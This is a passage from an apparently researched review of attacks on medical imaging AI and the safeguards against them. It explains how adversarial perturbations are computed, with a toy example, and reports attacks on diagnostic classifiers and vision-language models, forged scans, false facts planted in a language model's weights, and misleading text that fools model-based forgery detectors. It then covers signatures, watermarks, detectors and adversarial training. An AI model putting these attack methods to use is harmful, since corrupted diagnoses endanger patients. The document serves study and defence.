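Training on AI failures and holding clinicians accountable are still mainly proposals. Pesapane and colleagues recommend structured training on common AI mistakes and teaching with cases where radiologists and the AI disagreed. In his article on teaching radiology residents, Pesapane adds that radiologists should understand how a model performs on local patients and how it affects their own perception. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a 2026 article on breast imaging, notes that the field has limited direct evidence for several of the biases it discusses.

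Such training could plausibly help. Most of Jabbour's clinicians did not know that AI could be biased in the way the experiment tested, and knowing this might have helped them interpret the odd maps. But training can also make people suspicious of the wrong things. After Zhou and colleagues trained radiologists on edited mammograms, one of them called most real cancers fake. Radiologists who had just studied AI mistakes might likewise reject more correct AI readings. A useful test would compare how trained and untrained clinicians respond to both right and wrong AI readings.

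None of the experiments in this section varied whether clinicians were held accountable for their decisions. Mistakes in these experiments could not harm a patient, so clinicians might be more careful at work. However, accountability could also encourage them to follow the AI if they expect more blame for overruling a correct AI than for following a wrong one.

Making clinicians responsible for catching errors does not give them the ability to do so. The multi-society statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* notes that recent studies cast doubt on the hope that people and AI will catch each other's mistakes.

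## If only the AI is attacked, does the clinician catch the error?

If only the AI were attacked, clinicians would probably catch many of its wrong readings but follow a sizeable share of them. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. The closest evidence is *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), which showed radiologists genuine chest X-rays alongside invented AI results. When those results wrongly called X-rays normal, the radiologists missed between 21% and 33% of the cancers, compared with about 3% of the same cancers when they worked without AI.

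### How an attacker computes a perturbation

A diagnostic model is a long calculation that turns pixel values into a score. During training, its developers measure how far the output is from the correct answer, using a number called the loss, and adjust the model's internal weights to reduce it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, a study of tissue slides, describe the problem in roughly this form:

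find the d that maximises L(f(x + d), y), with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the original scan, d is the change, f is the model, y is the correct diagnosis and L is the loss. The bound ε (epsilon) keeps every pixel close to its original value, so a person sees little or no difference.

A toy model shows why such small changes can be enough. Suppose it takes images of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, 0.01 for half the pixels and −0.01 for the other half, and adds up the results. A positive total means disease. One patient's scan gives a total of 1, which the usual formula converts to a 73% probability of disease.

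The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, or about five of the 256 shades of grey in an ordinary image file. He darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, which is negligible, but there are 10,000 of them:

new total = 1 − (10,000 × 0.0002) = −1

The probability of disease falls to 27%, so the model classifies the patient as healthy. The perturbation is a hundred times more effective than random changes of the same size because every pixel change moves the total in the same direction. Random changes would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.02.

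In a real neural network, unlike a simple sum, the effect of each pixel depends on the others. The usual method is to calculate which direction to change each pixel's value to raise the loss, make a small change, and then recalculate, trimming any change that exceeds the bound.

Foote and colleagues used this method on a model that recognised tumour cells in small patches of breast tissue with 89% accuracy. Every attack succeeded, even when no pixel could change by more than half a brightness level, the smallest change that affects a stored value. They also computed one fixed pattern that an attacker could add to any patch without recalculating it. This pattern made the model miss the tumour in 319 (84.8%) of 376 new patches that it had previously classified correctly.

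### Three diagnostic models in 2018

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) drew medicine's attention to the problem early in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They built three models similar to the best published at the time: one to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one to detect melanoma in magnified photographs of the skin.

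They attacked each model in two ways. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and computes the perturbation on it. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the model, so he computes the perturbation on a substitute and hopes it also works on the real one.

| Task | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under white-box attack | Accuracy under black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
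| Diabetic eye disease | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Collapsed lung | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Melanoma | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

An accuracy of 0%, much worse than guessing, means the attack reversed every correct answer. The black-box attacks were nearly as damaging on two of the three tasks, but the substitute models had the same design as the targets, which makes a perturbation more likely to work on both. Finlayson and colleagues considered the shared design realistic because most medical imaging models of the time started from the same few networks.

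The models' confidence would not have warned anyone. It averaged 91% to 93% under black-box attack, compared with 90% to 96% on unaltered images.

The researchers also tried a computed patch, similar to a sticker, that covers part of the image. It reduced accuracy to below 10% on all three tasks, even as a black-box attack. A patch cut from a real image of the opposite diagnosis left accuracy much higher, between 67.5% and 92.1%. Anyone who looked at the image would see the patch, so this method suits cases that no person reviews.

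### Who would gain

Finlayson and colleagues looked for motives mainly in how Americans pay for healthcare. The diagnosis on a claim often determines the payment, and some doctors and hospitals already choose the billing codes that bring in the most money. The researchers cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. They expected insurers to start asking for AI confirmation of some diagnoses before paying, which would give people a reason to influence the AI.

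One of their examples starts from a real case, in which a Florida dermatologist was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An insurer might try to prevent such fraud by having an AI check every photograph for signs that surgery was necessary. A dishonest dermatologist could then perturb the photographs so that the AI always classified surgery as necessary. This would be easier than submitting pictures of someone else's melanoma, because skin, retinas and X-rays are distinctive enough for software to detect a different patient, while a perturbed photograph still shows the right one.

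Some attackers could also have a motive to make patients look healthier. If an insurer had to pay for eye surgery whenever an AI confirmed diabetic disease, it could perturb mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations. A drug company could perturb the scans in a clinical trial so that tumours seemed to respond to treatment.

These cases are all hypothetical, but they show where a clinician's vigilance would not help. The dermatologist is the attacker, and the insurer's software decides without a doctor looking at the picture. By 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration had already approved an AI that could make a diagnosis without a clinician's input.

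### Attacks on medical vision-language models

The models of 2018 gave one of two answers, while a vision-language model takes an image and a written question and can write a whole report. Commercial vision-language models usually run on their developers' servers, so an attacker cannot examine their weights and has to use a substitute model.

*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attack of this kind. The software first identifies the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis and leaves it untouched. It then alters patches of the background to reduce the target model's attention to the disease, using freely available image models as substitutes for the target. In one example, a model that had described a possible brain tumour on an MRI reported the scan as completely normal after the attack.

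The attack was tested on 1,000 images, including X-rays, CTs, MRIs, mammograms and ultrasound scans. An AI judge compared each model's answers before and after the attack and scored how far the diagnosis had shifted, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Target model | Type | Score for diagnostic shift |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL-8B | Open, general | 0.79 |
| QwenVL-7B | Open, general | 0.75 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Medical | 0.68 |
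| GPT-5 | Commercial | 0.46 to 0.51, depending on the type of scan |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Commercial | 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the type of scan |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical, trained to reason | about 0.39 |

(The range for GPT-5 leaves out ultrasound, because the paper labels those figures "predicted" without making clear whether anyone measured them.)

The judge gave higher scores for plausible changes to the findings and lower scores if, for instance, an X-ray report began to describe an MRI, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that the model misdiagnosed half of the patients. Vision-language models may also word their answers differently each time, so the score should be compared with the difference between two answers about the same unaltered image. In a smaller test that counted wrong classifications of 100 chest X-rays, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against BioMedLlama-Vision.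 How much of that figure is due to the attack depends on how often the model misclassifies unaltered X-rays.

The changes to the images were also more visible than Ghosh and colleagues suggest by calling them imperceptible. Three medical interns rated the images' quality at 3.5 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant noticeable changes and 5 meant indistinguishable from the original. Smaller changes had less effect. Lowering the maximum change to each pixel from about 6% of the brightness range to under 2% reduced the attack's score against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.48 to 0.33. An attacker without access to the model therefore seems to have to choose between a stronger attack and a less visible one, a choice that Foote and colleagues, who had their model's weights, did not face.

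Two other papers provide narrower evidence. In one illustrated case from *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), perturbing a chest X-ray changed GPT-4.1's diagnosis from lung opacity (a hazy area) to COVID-19, with high confidence both times. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that perturbations limited to about 2% caused a chest X-ray model to misclassify images. The paper describes these changes as invisible, but this was the researchers' own impression, which they did not test with readers.

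Defences help somewhat. Ghosh and colleagues tried simple ones, such as adding random noise to the image, and the score fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 for QwenVL and from 0.68 to about 0.32 for BioMedLlama-Vision. Developers can also include perturbed images in the training data, which is called adversarial training. Finlayson and colleagues warned that this tended to make models less accurate on ordinary images, so a hospital might accept more everyday mistakes in return for protection against a rare attack. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* found no such loss when the training set was large enough and the model handled ordinary and perturbed images separately during training. However, a model's accuracy on ordinary scans does not show how well it withstands an attack.

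Commercial models appear harder to mislead than small open ones, but attacks still change their answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, so their scores may not apply to the models that have replaced them.

### The argument that a radiologist would notice

Zhou and colleagues expected radiologists to easily catch an attack aimed only at the AI, because the AI's answer would not fit the image, which would look unchanged. This was their reason for studying edited mammograms instead. The radiologists in their study never saw a perturbed image or an AI reading, so the study did not test this expectation.

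A clinician can catch the AI's error only if the perturbation doesn't also change their own reading of the image. Foote and colleagues tested this with a pathologist, who looked for tumour cells in 20 patches and in perturbed versions of them that had all misled the model. The pathologist went through the set twice and recognised the tumour in 17 and then 18 of the originals, and in 18 of the perturbed patches both times. This is good evidence that such perturbations leave a clinician's reading intact, but it comes from one person. Every patch also contained a tumour, so the test could not show whether a perturbation might make healthy tissue look diseased.

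However, the pathologist did not see the model's answer. Zhou and colleagues' argument also requires clinicians who see a wrong answer to form their own opinion and then prefer it. Research on automation bias gives reasons to doubt this. For example, the breast screening readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment found far fewer cancers when an AI had left them unmarked, even though the cancers were just as visible.

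Bernstein and colleagues' experiment comes closer to an attack, because the researchers chose which AI results would be wrong. Radiologists examined 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. They did this four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then with what they believed were three different AI programs. The researchers had written all the AI results themselves and made 12 of them wrong, calling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal.

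| What the radiologists saw | Missed the four cancers that the AI called normal | Recommended a CT for the eight healthy patients that the AI called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, not saved in the patient's file | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result, saved in the file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, saved, with boxes around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Finlayson and colleagues had predicted that attackers would choose borderline cases, where experts disagree and human review could hardly detect the interference. The eight healthy patients were borderline, since radiologists working alone sent half of them for a CT. But the four cancers were not, since radiologists working alone almost always acted on them. They still missed a fifth to a third of these cancers when the word "Normal" appeared in the corner of the image.

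These percentages are estimates from a statistical model, and each figure for the missed cancers comes from only 20 readings (four X-rays and five radiologists). The true rate with a saved AI result could plausibly be from 22% to 47%. The researchers excluded a sixth radiologist who had partly guessed the purpose of the study, so the results describe people who believed the AI was real, as radiologists probably would in a real attack.

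Radiologists were somewhat more willing to contradict the AI when they thought nobody would keep its result. The difference was significant for the false alarms but not for the missed cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists may see agreeing with a recorded AI result as the safer choice if a case goes to court.

An older study they cite found a similar effect with computer-aided detection, a forerunner of today's AI. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of readers who used it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of readers who worked without it.

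A radiologist who rejects the AI's wrong reading gives the patient the right diagnosis but may not notice the attack, which can then continue. Bernstein and colleagues quote typical figures for chest X-ray AI that imply false alarms in 11 of every 100 healthy patients and misses in 13 of every 100 diseased ones. A radiologist who is used to overruling the software at these rates will treat one more wrong answer as an ordinary mistake.

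### What happened when people saw attacked photographs

One experiment outside medicine did show people perturbed images together with the AI's resulting answers. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, recruited 320 members of the public online. Each person saw photographs with an AI's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. One group judged everyday objects and animals, and another judged breeds of dog. In a third of the photographs, a perturbation had caused the AI to give a wrong label, and participants did not know which photographs these were.

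Some participants also saw an explanation, such as a Grad-CAM heat map or three similar pictures from the AI's training set. The table gives the share of wrong labels that they accepted. (Some of the figures for perturbed photographs are calculated from the published averages, so they are approximate.)

| Shown with the label | Everyday images, ordinary AI errors | Everyday images, perturbed | Dog breeds, ordinary AI errors | Dog breeds, perturbed |
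|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 39% | 29% | 58% | 32% |
| Confidence and heat map | 41% | 30% | 61% | 35% |
| Confidence and similar pictures | 37% | 25% | 67% | 42% |

The results partly support Zhou and colleagues. People accepted fewer of the errors caused by perturbations than of the AI's ordinary errors, perhaps because pictures that an AI gets wrong on its own tend to confuse people too. But the researchers deliberately included ordinary errors that the AI made with high confidence, which may have widened the gap.

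Participants still accepted at least a quarter of the labels that the attack had made wrong, although nothing important in the photographs had changed. Eleven machine-learning researchers who took the everyday version did no better, accepting 31 of 110 such labels (28%), so knowing how AI works apparently gave little protection.

Explanations made matters worse in the dog breed task because the similar pictures often showed a nearly identical breed, which made a wrong label look reasonable to people who could not tell the breeds apart. Radiologists know far more about X-rays than most people know about dogs, but many diagnoses depend on equally fine distinctions.

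The heat maps did not help in either version. Foote and colleagues found that a perturbation can also change a model's saliency map, moving the emphasis from tumour cells to harmless tissue. A clinician could in principle notice this change, but odd-looking maps made little difference in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

### The experiment that nobody has done

A direct test would show clinicians genuine scans alongside the output an AI actually produced from attacked copies of them. It would need to compare four conditions for the same scans: no AI, a correct AI reading, an ordinary AI error and an error caused by a perturbation. Each radiologist would see each scan in only one randomly chosen condition, to prevent the practice effects that complicated several of the explanation experiments.

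The main result should be the misdiagnosis rate in a blind reading, and the researchers should ask the clinicians only afterwards whether anything seemed wrong. The scans should include clear and borderline cases, and some attacks should hide disease while others add false signs of it.

Such a study would have to be large. If clinicians followed 36% of ordinary AI errors and 26% of errors caused by an attack, detecting that difference reliably would take about 330 readings of each kind. With a panel of 20 radiologists, that is about 17 of each kind per person, and more once the researchers allow for each person's habits. AI errors should also be rare in the study, as they would be with a good AI. If they made up 5% of the total, each radiologist would have to read about 680 scans.

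### Why the rates cannot simply be multiplied

Until someone runs that experiment, it is tempting to combine the figures that exist. Suppose an attack flips the AI reading on every scan, and clinicians follow wrong advice in 36% of cases, the rate among the six breast radiologists who saw an altered AI category before deciding. Then:

share of final readings that are wrong = 100% × 36% = 36%

If the attack worked only as well as Finlayson and colleagues' black-box attack on chest X-rays, which left the AI wrong on about 85% of images, 31% of readings would be wrong. An attack that always worked would make 50% of readings wrong if clinicians followed wrong advice half of the time, as the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment did. It would make 18% wrong if clinicians followed wrong advice only as often as the breast radiologists did when they also saw maps.

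The calculation shows how the two steps combine, but its result depends almost entirely on which experiment the second number comes from. The 36% comes from mammogram categories that researchers had moved by a single step. A successful attack might turn "cancer" into "normal", which could be easier to notice, or it might remove a mark, leaving the clinician nothing to disagree with. The calculation also leaves out the mistakes that clinicians would have made anyway. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, the rate of unnecessary CT recommendations was between 80% and 86% when the AI gave false alarms, but only about 29 to 35 percentage points of that were due to the AI.

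Multiplying two averages also assumes that attacks succeed equally often whether a scan makes clinicians easy or hard to mislead. In an invented example, 20 of 100 attacked scans are borderline and 80 are clear. The attack flips the AI reading on all 20 borderline scans and 40 of the clear ones, a 60% success rate. Clinicians follow wrong readings on 70% of borderline scans and 10% of clear ones, an average of 22% across all 100 scans. Multiplying 60% by 22% predicts 13 wrong diagnoses, but the attack causes 14 on borderline scans and four on clear ones, for a total of 18.

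The scores from vision-language models are even harder to use in the calculation, because an AI judge's rating of 0.48 does not mean a 48% chance of a wrong diagnosis. Even an exact figure for attacked scans would not give a patient's risk, because that also depends on how often attacks happen, and this is unknown.

### When the AI confirms the deception

An edited scan can mislead a clinician even if she doesn't trust the AI. In Mirsky and colleagues' blind trial, radiologists working without AI diagnosed nearly every injected cancer because they could see it on the scan. A clinician can protect her patient by ignoring the AI if an attacker perturbs only the AI's copy of the scan, but not if he edits the scan before it reaches either of them, because she then sees the same false evidence.

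Whether the AI helps therefore depends on whether the image the clinician sees is genuine and whether the AI's reading matches the patient's true condition. In the table below, a scan with an invisible perturbation counts as genuine because it still shows the patient's true anatomy.

| Image on the clinician's screen | AI reading right for the patient | AI reading wrong for the patient |
|---|---|---|
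| Genuine | Ordinary work: the image and the AI both support the right diagnosis | Perturbation, altered output or ordinary AI error: the image contradicts the AI |
| Edited | The AI analysed an unedited copy, or failed to respond to the edit: the AI contradicts the image | The AI analysed the same edited scan: the AI confirms the false image |

An attacker could make an AI misread a genuine scan by altering the model instead of the image. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2023) planted false medical facts in a text-only language model by altering 1.1% of its weights, and its performance on other tasks stayed the same (*Medical Foundation Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*).

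The worst case is an edited image with an AI reading that agrees with it. Mirsky and colleagues' edits misled both the radiologists and the AI. They stressed this because some radiologists use such software to support their work. Agreement between a clinician and an AI is normally reassuring, because if each is wrong on 10% of scans and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1%. But if each is wrong on 90% of edited scans, both must be wrong on at least 80% of them. The AI then adds almost no protection, and its agreement may persuade a hesitant radiologist to recommend surgery.

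Adding another AI would not necessarily help, because an edited scan would still contain the false tumour when the second model received it. Black-box attacks work because a perturbation computed on one model often misleads others.

The AI can independently check the image only if it analysed a copy the attacker did not reach. It could also be right by accident. Zhou and colleagues' AI failed to report about a third of the cancers the software had inserted, but it also missed many genuine cancers, so a radiologist would have had little reason to believe it.

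Even an independent AI reading may not help the clinician, because two different attacks can produce the same disagreement, in which she sees a tumour and the AI reports none. If someone has perturbed the AI's copy of the scan, the tumour is real and she should overrule the AI. But the AI is right if the tumour was injected into her copy, and overruling it would mean treating a healthy person. Zhou and colleagues' advice to trust the visible anatomy gives the right answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second. To tell them apart, she would have to know whether the scan on her screen matches the one the AI analysed, and whether either matches the scanner's original output.

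## Which safeguards do not depend on the clinician's eye?

The strongest safeguard against edited scans is a digital signature added by the scanner, because it exposes any later change to the file, however realistic the result looks. Few hospitals seem to use one. Software that searches for traces of forgery has caught more than 90% of fakes in several tests, but it can flag more than half of genuine scans as fake when they come from an unfamiliar source. Other measures protect the diagnostic AI, though not against a well-edited scan.

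### How a signature exposes a changed scan

The scanner runs the image data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. The scanner then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number stored only on the scanner, to produce the signature. It saves the signature in the file with a certificate, which names the key's owner and contains the matching public key.

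When a radiologist opens the scan, the viewing program recalculates the hash from the pixels it received and uses the public key to recover the original hash from the signature. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the data since the scanner signed it.

In a toy example of the arithmetic, the image has four pixels with the values 12, 40, 25 and 60, the private key is 7 and the public key is 3. "Mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33.

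hash = (12 + 40 + 25 + 60) mod 33 = 5

signature = 5⁷ mod 33 = 14

hash recovered by the viewer = 14³ mod 33 = 5

If a forger brightens the third pixel from 25 to 28, the viewer calculates a hash of 8, but the signature still gives 5, so the check fails. To pass the check, the forger would need the signature for 8, which is 2, and calculating it requires the private key. Anyone could guess a key this small, but real keys have hundreds of digits. A plain sum is also a poor hash, because the forger could darken another pixel by 3 to restore the total. Cryptographers design real hash functions so that nobody can feasibly find a replacement image with the same hash.

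The DICOM standard already provides for all this. Its current edition, DICOM (2026), lets manufacturers choose among several hash functions, including MD5, despite a note that its inventors advise against using it. DICOM (2024) describes a signature by the creator of the image that serves as a lifetime check that the pixels have not changed, but manufacturers do not have to include it. DICOM (2026) also describes a signature that a technician or physician can request when approving an image. This signature proves only that the pixels have not changed since the approval, so it would certify an image that was edited between the scanner and the approval.

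A signature protects only the parts of the file it covers. Innolitics, a website that reproduces the standard, shows an example in which the main signature covers the pixels and a few other items. If those items left out the patient's name, someone could file one patient's genuine scan under another's name without invalidating the signature. But if the signature covered the name, a hospital that removed the name before sending the scan to an outside AI would invalidate it.

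### What a signature cannot establish

A false scan can carry a valid signature. If someone had tampered with the scanner's software before the scan was signed, the scanner would sign the false image. A forger could also create a new pair of keys and sign a synthetic scan, so the viewer has to check that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer. Under DICOM, each site decides how to create and distribute certificates, so a hospital that receives a disc from another hospital needs a way to know which certificates to accept.

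A hospital could sign its archive of old scans today, but this would certify any edits already in it. An intruder could also edit a signed scan and delete the signature. The viewer can treat a missing signature as a warning only when nearly every scanner adds one, because until then many genuine scans will have none.

The check also misses changes made after it. Mirsky and colleagues point out that malicious software could alter a scan inside the viewing program. Diagnostic AI has a similar weak point, because the software usually resizes the image and adjusts its brightness before analysing it, and an intruder could add a perturbation at that stage.

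Digital signatures would resolve much of the uncertainty when a radiologist sees a tumour and the AI reports none. If both the radiologist's viewer and the AI server have verified the scanner's signature on their copies, nobody has edited either file since the scan. The AI server could also sign its results, which would reveal whether someone altered them on the way back, but not whether the AI itself made an error.

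### How many hospitals use signatures and encryption?

The idea of signing medical images dates back to at least 1995, when an article cited by Shahriyar and colleagues discussed it. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues called signatures made by the scanner the best way to detect their attack. Some suppliers offered the feature, but the team had not seen it in use. The security writer Bruce Schneier commented on their paper that he did not think the medical device industry had considered data integrity at all (Schneier (2019), in *Maliciously Tampering with Medical Imagery*). His comment was too harsh on the people who write the standard, but it fairly described the hospital networks Mirsky's team had seen.

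Encrypted transfer was also rare. Encryption scrambles a scan as it crosses the network, so a device hidden on the line cannot read it or change it unnoticed. This would have defeated the interception that Mirsky and colleagues carried out in a working hospital. They asked the supplier of that hospital's image system, which had more than 2,000 installations, why the traffic was unencrypted. The company replied that its hospitals did not switch encryption on because "it is not common practice". Some image systems did not support encryption at all. Encryption in transit also does not protect files stored on a server that an intruder controls.

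These observations are seven years old, and there seems to be no recent survey of how many hospitals sign or encrypt their scans. Indirect evidence suggests that practice has not changed much. Nearly all the exposed image servers that Yaben and colleagues counted in January 2026 let anyone connect. Two months later, RSNA reported that the synthetic X-ray researchers were still recommending that hospitals adopt signatures linked to the technologist and attached automatically when the image is taken.

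### Watermarks

A hospital can hide a pattern, called an invisible watermark, in the pixels of its genuine scans so that later edits damage it. In the simplest design, the software replaces the last binary digit of every pixel value with a secret pattern. Inserting a tumour overwrites the pattern in that area, so the damage shows where the edit is. A digital signature, by contrast, shows only that something in the signed data has changed.

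The drawback is that the watermark changes the image. In a scan with 4,096 levels of grey, replacing the last binary digit moves a pixel by at most one level, which nobody would see. Watermarks that survive compression or resizing need larger changes. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical product that used watermarks and suggested this was because the added noise might interfere with diagnosis, but they did not measure whether it does.

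Companies that make image generators can also watermark their output to identify it as synthetic. This helps against a careless forger who uses one of those products, but not against one who uses a tool that adds no watermark, such as CT-GAN, whose code anyone can download. A forger may also be able to remove the watermark, for example by cropping the image. A watermark is therefore good evidence that a scan is synthetic, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that the scan is authentic.

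### How well do automated detectors work?

A forgery detector needs no cooperation from the scanner or the forger. It gives each image a score for how synthetic it looks and flags those above a threshold. Shahriyar and colleagues set theirs with 3,000 genuine chest X-rays from the NIH collection. For each new image, they calculated:

p = (1 + number of the 3,000 genuine X-rays that score at least as high) / 3,001

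The detector flagged an image if p was 0.05 or less, meaning that no more than 149 of the 3,000 genuine X-rays looked as suspicious as that image. This keeps false alarms to about 5% of genuine X-rays, but only if new ones resemble those 3,000.

Ordinary file compression broke that condition. After the researchers saved the X-rays as medium-quality JPEGs, the detector flagged 82% of the genuine ones as fake. Resetting the threshold using compressed X-rays cut false alarms to 6.5%, but the detector then caught only about half of the fakes. Training the detector on compressed, shrunk or cropped images raised its detection of the unfamiliar generator's fakes by an average of 15 percentage points across 13 conditions.

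The detector may partly have learned to recognise which collection an image came from. A much cruder program using only six statistics about pixel brightness caught 56% of the same fakes while flagging 2% of the genuine X-rays. Recognising the collection would also explain why the main detector flagged 59% of genuine X-rays from Indiana University. A second version, built on an AI trained on medical images, flagged 16% of them, so the choice of underlying model makes a large difference.

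The best-documented detector for edited scans is MedForge-Reasoner, which marks a suspicious area before giving reasons and a verdict. In its developers' own test, reported in *MedForge*, it missed 140 of 20,000 edited images and flagged 89 of 10,000 genuine ones. It caught removed lesions as often as injected ones, whereas radiologists in the CT-GAN experiment rarely noticed a removal, even after a warning. Software can look for traces left by editing, whether or not there is a lesion to examine.

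The developers also trained a version without images from four of the ten editing programs. It caught about 94% of all the edits in the test and wrongly flagged 7% of genuine images. But the test also included edits from the six programs used in training. If it caught 99% of those, it caught only about 87% of the edits from the other four.

Shahriyar and colleagues then tested MedForge-Reasoner independently, and it did far worse. It labelled as fake 178 of 300 genuine NIH X-rays (59%) and 173 of 300 synthetic X-rays from one generator (58%), so it was no better than guessing at telling these two sets apart. It caught 83% of the fakes from another generator. This was a somewhat unfair test of detection, because the developers had designed the software to find local edits and the fake X-rays were synthetic throughout, but that does not excuse the false alarms on genuine X-rays.

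*MedForge-RSI* (2026), a later paper by two of the MedForge researchers, reports similar figures for the detector it aims to improve. That detector caught 99% of fakes but also flagged 40% of authentic scans as fake. Its accuracy fell to 77% on images from an unfamiliar family of generators, and to 59% on images that had been resized, printed or compressed again.

| Detector and test | Who tested it | Fakes caught | Genuine images flagged |
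|---|---|---|---|
| Shahriyar and colleagues' detector, unfamiliar generator | Its developers | 94% | 5% |
| The same, after JPEG compression | Its developers | 99% | 82% |
| The same, after compression, with a new threshold | Its developers | 49% | 6.5% |
| MedForge-Reasoner, familiar editing programs | Its developers | 99% | 1% |
| MedForge-Reasoner, four of ten programs unfamiliar | Its developers | 94% | 7% |
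| MedForge-Reasoner, synthetic X-rays from two generators | Shahriyar and colleagues | 58% and 83% | 59% |
| Detector examined in *MedForge-RSI* | Two MedForge researchers | 99% | 40% |

Even the 5% false-alarm rate in the first row would mean about 500 false alarms in every 10,000 genuine scans, too many for a hospital where fakes are rare. An insurer checking a few disputed claims could make better use of such a detector.

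MRI detectors have the same trouble with unfamiliar equipment. *The K-Space Signature* (Raciti, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for synthetic brain scans. The software separates each scan into coarse and fine patterns, then subtracts the average for genuine brains. This removes most of the anatomy and leaves traces of the scanner or the image generator. The paper reports accuracy above 99% on scans from several generators.

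The researchers then trained versions of the detector on one manufacturer's scans and one generator's fakes, and tested them on scanner models not used in training. Accuracy was between 88% and 93% for ten of the 12 versions, but 76% and 49% for the other two. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, was only 0.68 to 0.79. One version also separated genuine scans almost perfectly from the fakes of unfamiliar generators, yet labelled only 55% correctly because its threshold was wrong. A hospital would have to set the threshold before seeing a forger's work.

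The synthetic brain scans also carried traces resembling those of Siemens scanners, probably because the generators had learned from Siemens images. As generators get better at copying this kind of noise, detectors that rely on it may become less useful. Mirsky and colleagues also tried a method from photography that looks for breaks in a camera's characteristic noise. It did not work on their edited CTs without adaptation, because building a CT image from X-ray measurements alters the noise.

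General-purpose AI models are poor detectors, partly because the text that comes with an image influences them too easily. Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Text Over Image*, gave models chest X-rays and skin photographs with a short record, changing only one line about the source. When the line stated that an AI tool had edited the image, the models' accuracy on genuine images fell by an average of 61.1%. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, went from recognising 97.6% of genuine NIH X-rays to none. Many models also missed most real edits when given only the image. A forger can write "hospital" in the source line, and someone who wants to discredit a genuine scan can label it AI-edited.

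Telling the models to ignore the line of text hardly helped. Chiu and colleagues got better results with a procedure that replaces suspicious entries with "unknown" and queries the model again. It restored accuracy to as much as 99.8% in cases where the text had changed a model's answer, but it cannot help a model spot edits in the image itself.

*Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a detector that outperformed human experts on several types of scan. That claim needs an independent test too, because MedForge-Reasoner's results fell so far when other researchers tested it.

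### Checking where a scan came from

Shahriyar and colleagues conclude that research collections should keep a separate record of each image's origin and intended use. In their system, the claim that an image comes from a real examination is marked verified, unsupported or unknown. A file that arrives without proof stays "unknown", even if the image passes every visual check.

They demonstrated this with eight X-rays submitted under various claims. The system rejected every unsupported claim of a real examination and accepted synthetic images that the sender had declared as training material. Adding the visual checks reduced the number of verified genuine examinations it accepted to two of four. The system's designers ran this small demonstration without connecting it to a real hospital. But the same approach would suit an insurer, who could ask the hospital to confirm that the examination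 took place instead of studying the image. It depends on the hospital keeping its records honestly and securely.

### Making diagnostic AI harder to mislead

Adversarial training prepares a model for perturbed images. In each round, the developers compute the perturbation that would currently do the most damage to each training image, then adjust the model to give the right answer anyway. In the notation used earlier for attacks, they look for:

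the weights that minimise the average of [the largest L(f(x + d), y) with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i]

The toy model from the previous section shows why this works and what the drawback may be. That model added up faint clues from 10,000 pixels, and changing each pixel by 0.02 lowered its total from 1 to −1. Suppose another model gives the same patient a total of 1 using only 100 pixels, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. The same attack now lowers the total by 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2, to 0.8, and the model still reports disease. But it does not use the faint clues in the other 9,900 pixels, some of which may have been useful on ordinary scans.

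Adversarial training can considerably reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) tested models on small photographs of everyday objects. A normally trained model was 95.2% accurate on unaltered photographs, while an adversarially trained one was 87.3% accurate. Under attack, the second model was still right on 45.8% of images. Medical models may avoid this loss of ordinary accuracy, since one study described earlier found none when the training set was large enough. A hospital would need to know a particular product's accuracy both on ordinary scans and under attack.

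Adversarial training also protects only against the sort of change that the developers anticipated, and it offers no protection from a realistic edit.

Software can also screen each image by testing whether it is unusual or whether the AI's answer changes after slight blurring. An attacker who knows about such a check can look for a perturbation that passes it, and the check will also reject some genuine scans. Shahriyar and colleagues tested a combination of two checks, one for image quality and one for synthetic origin, which together excluded 662 of 2,297 genuine X-rays (29%), mostly on grounds of quality.

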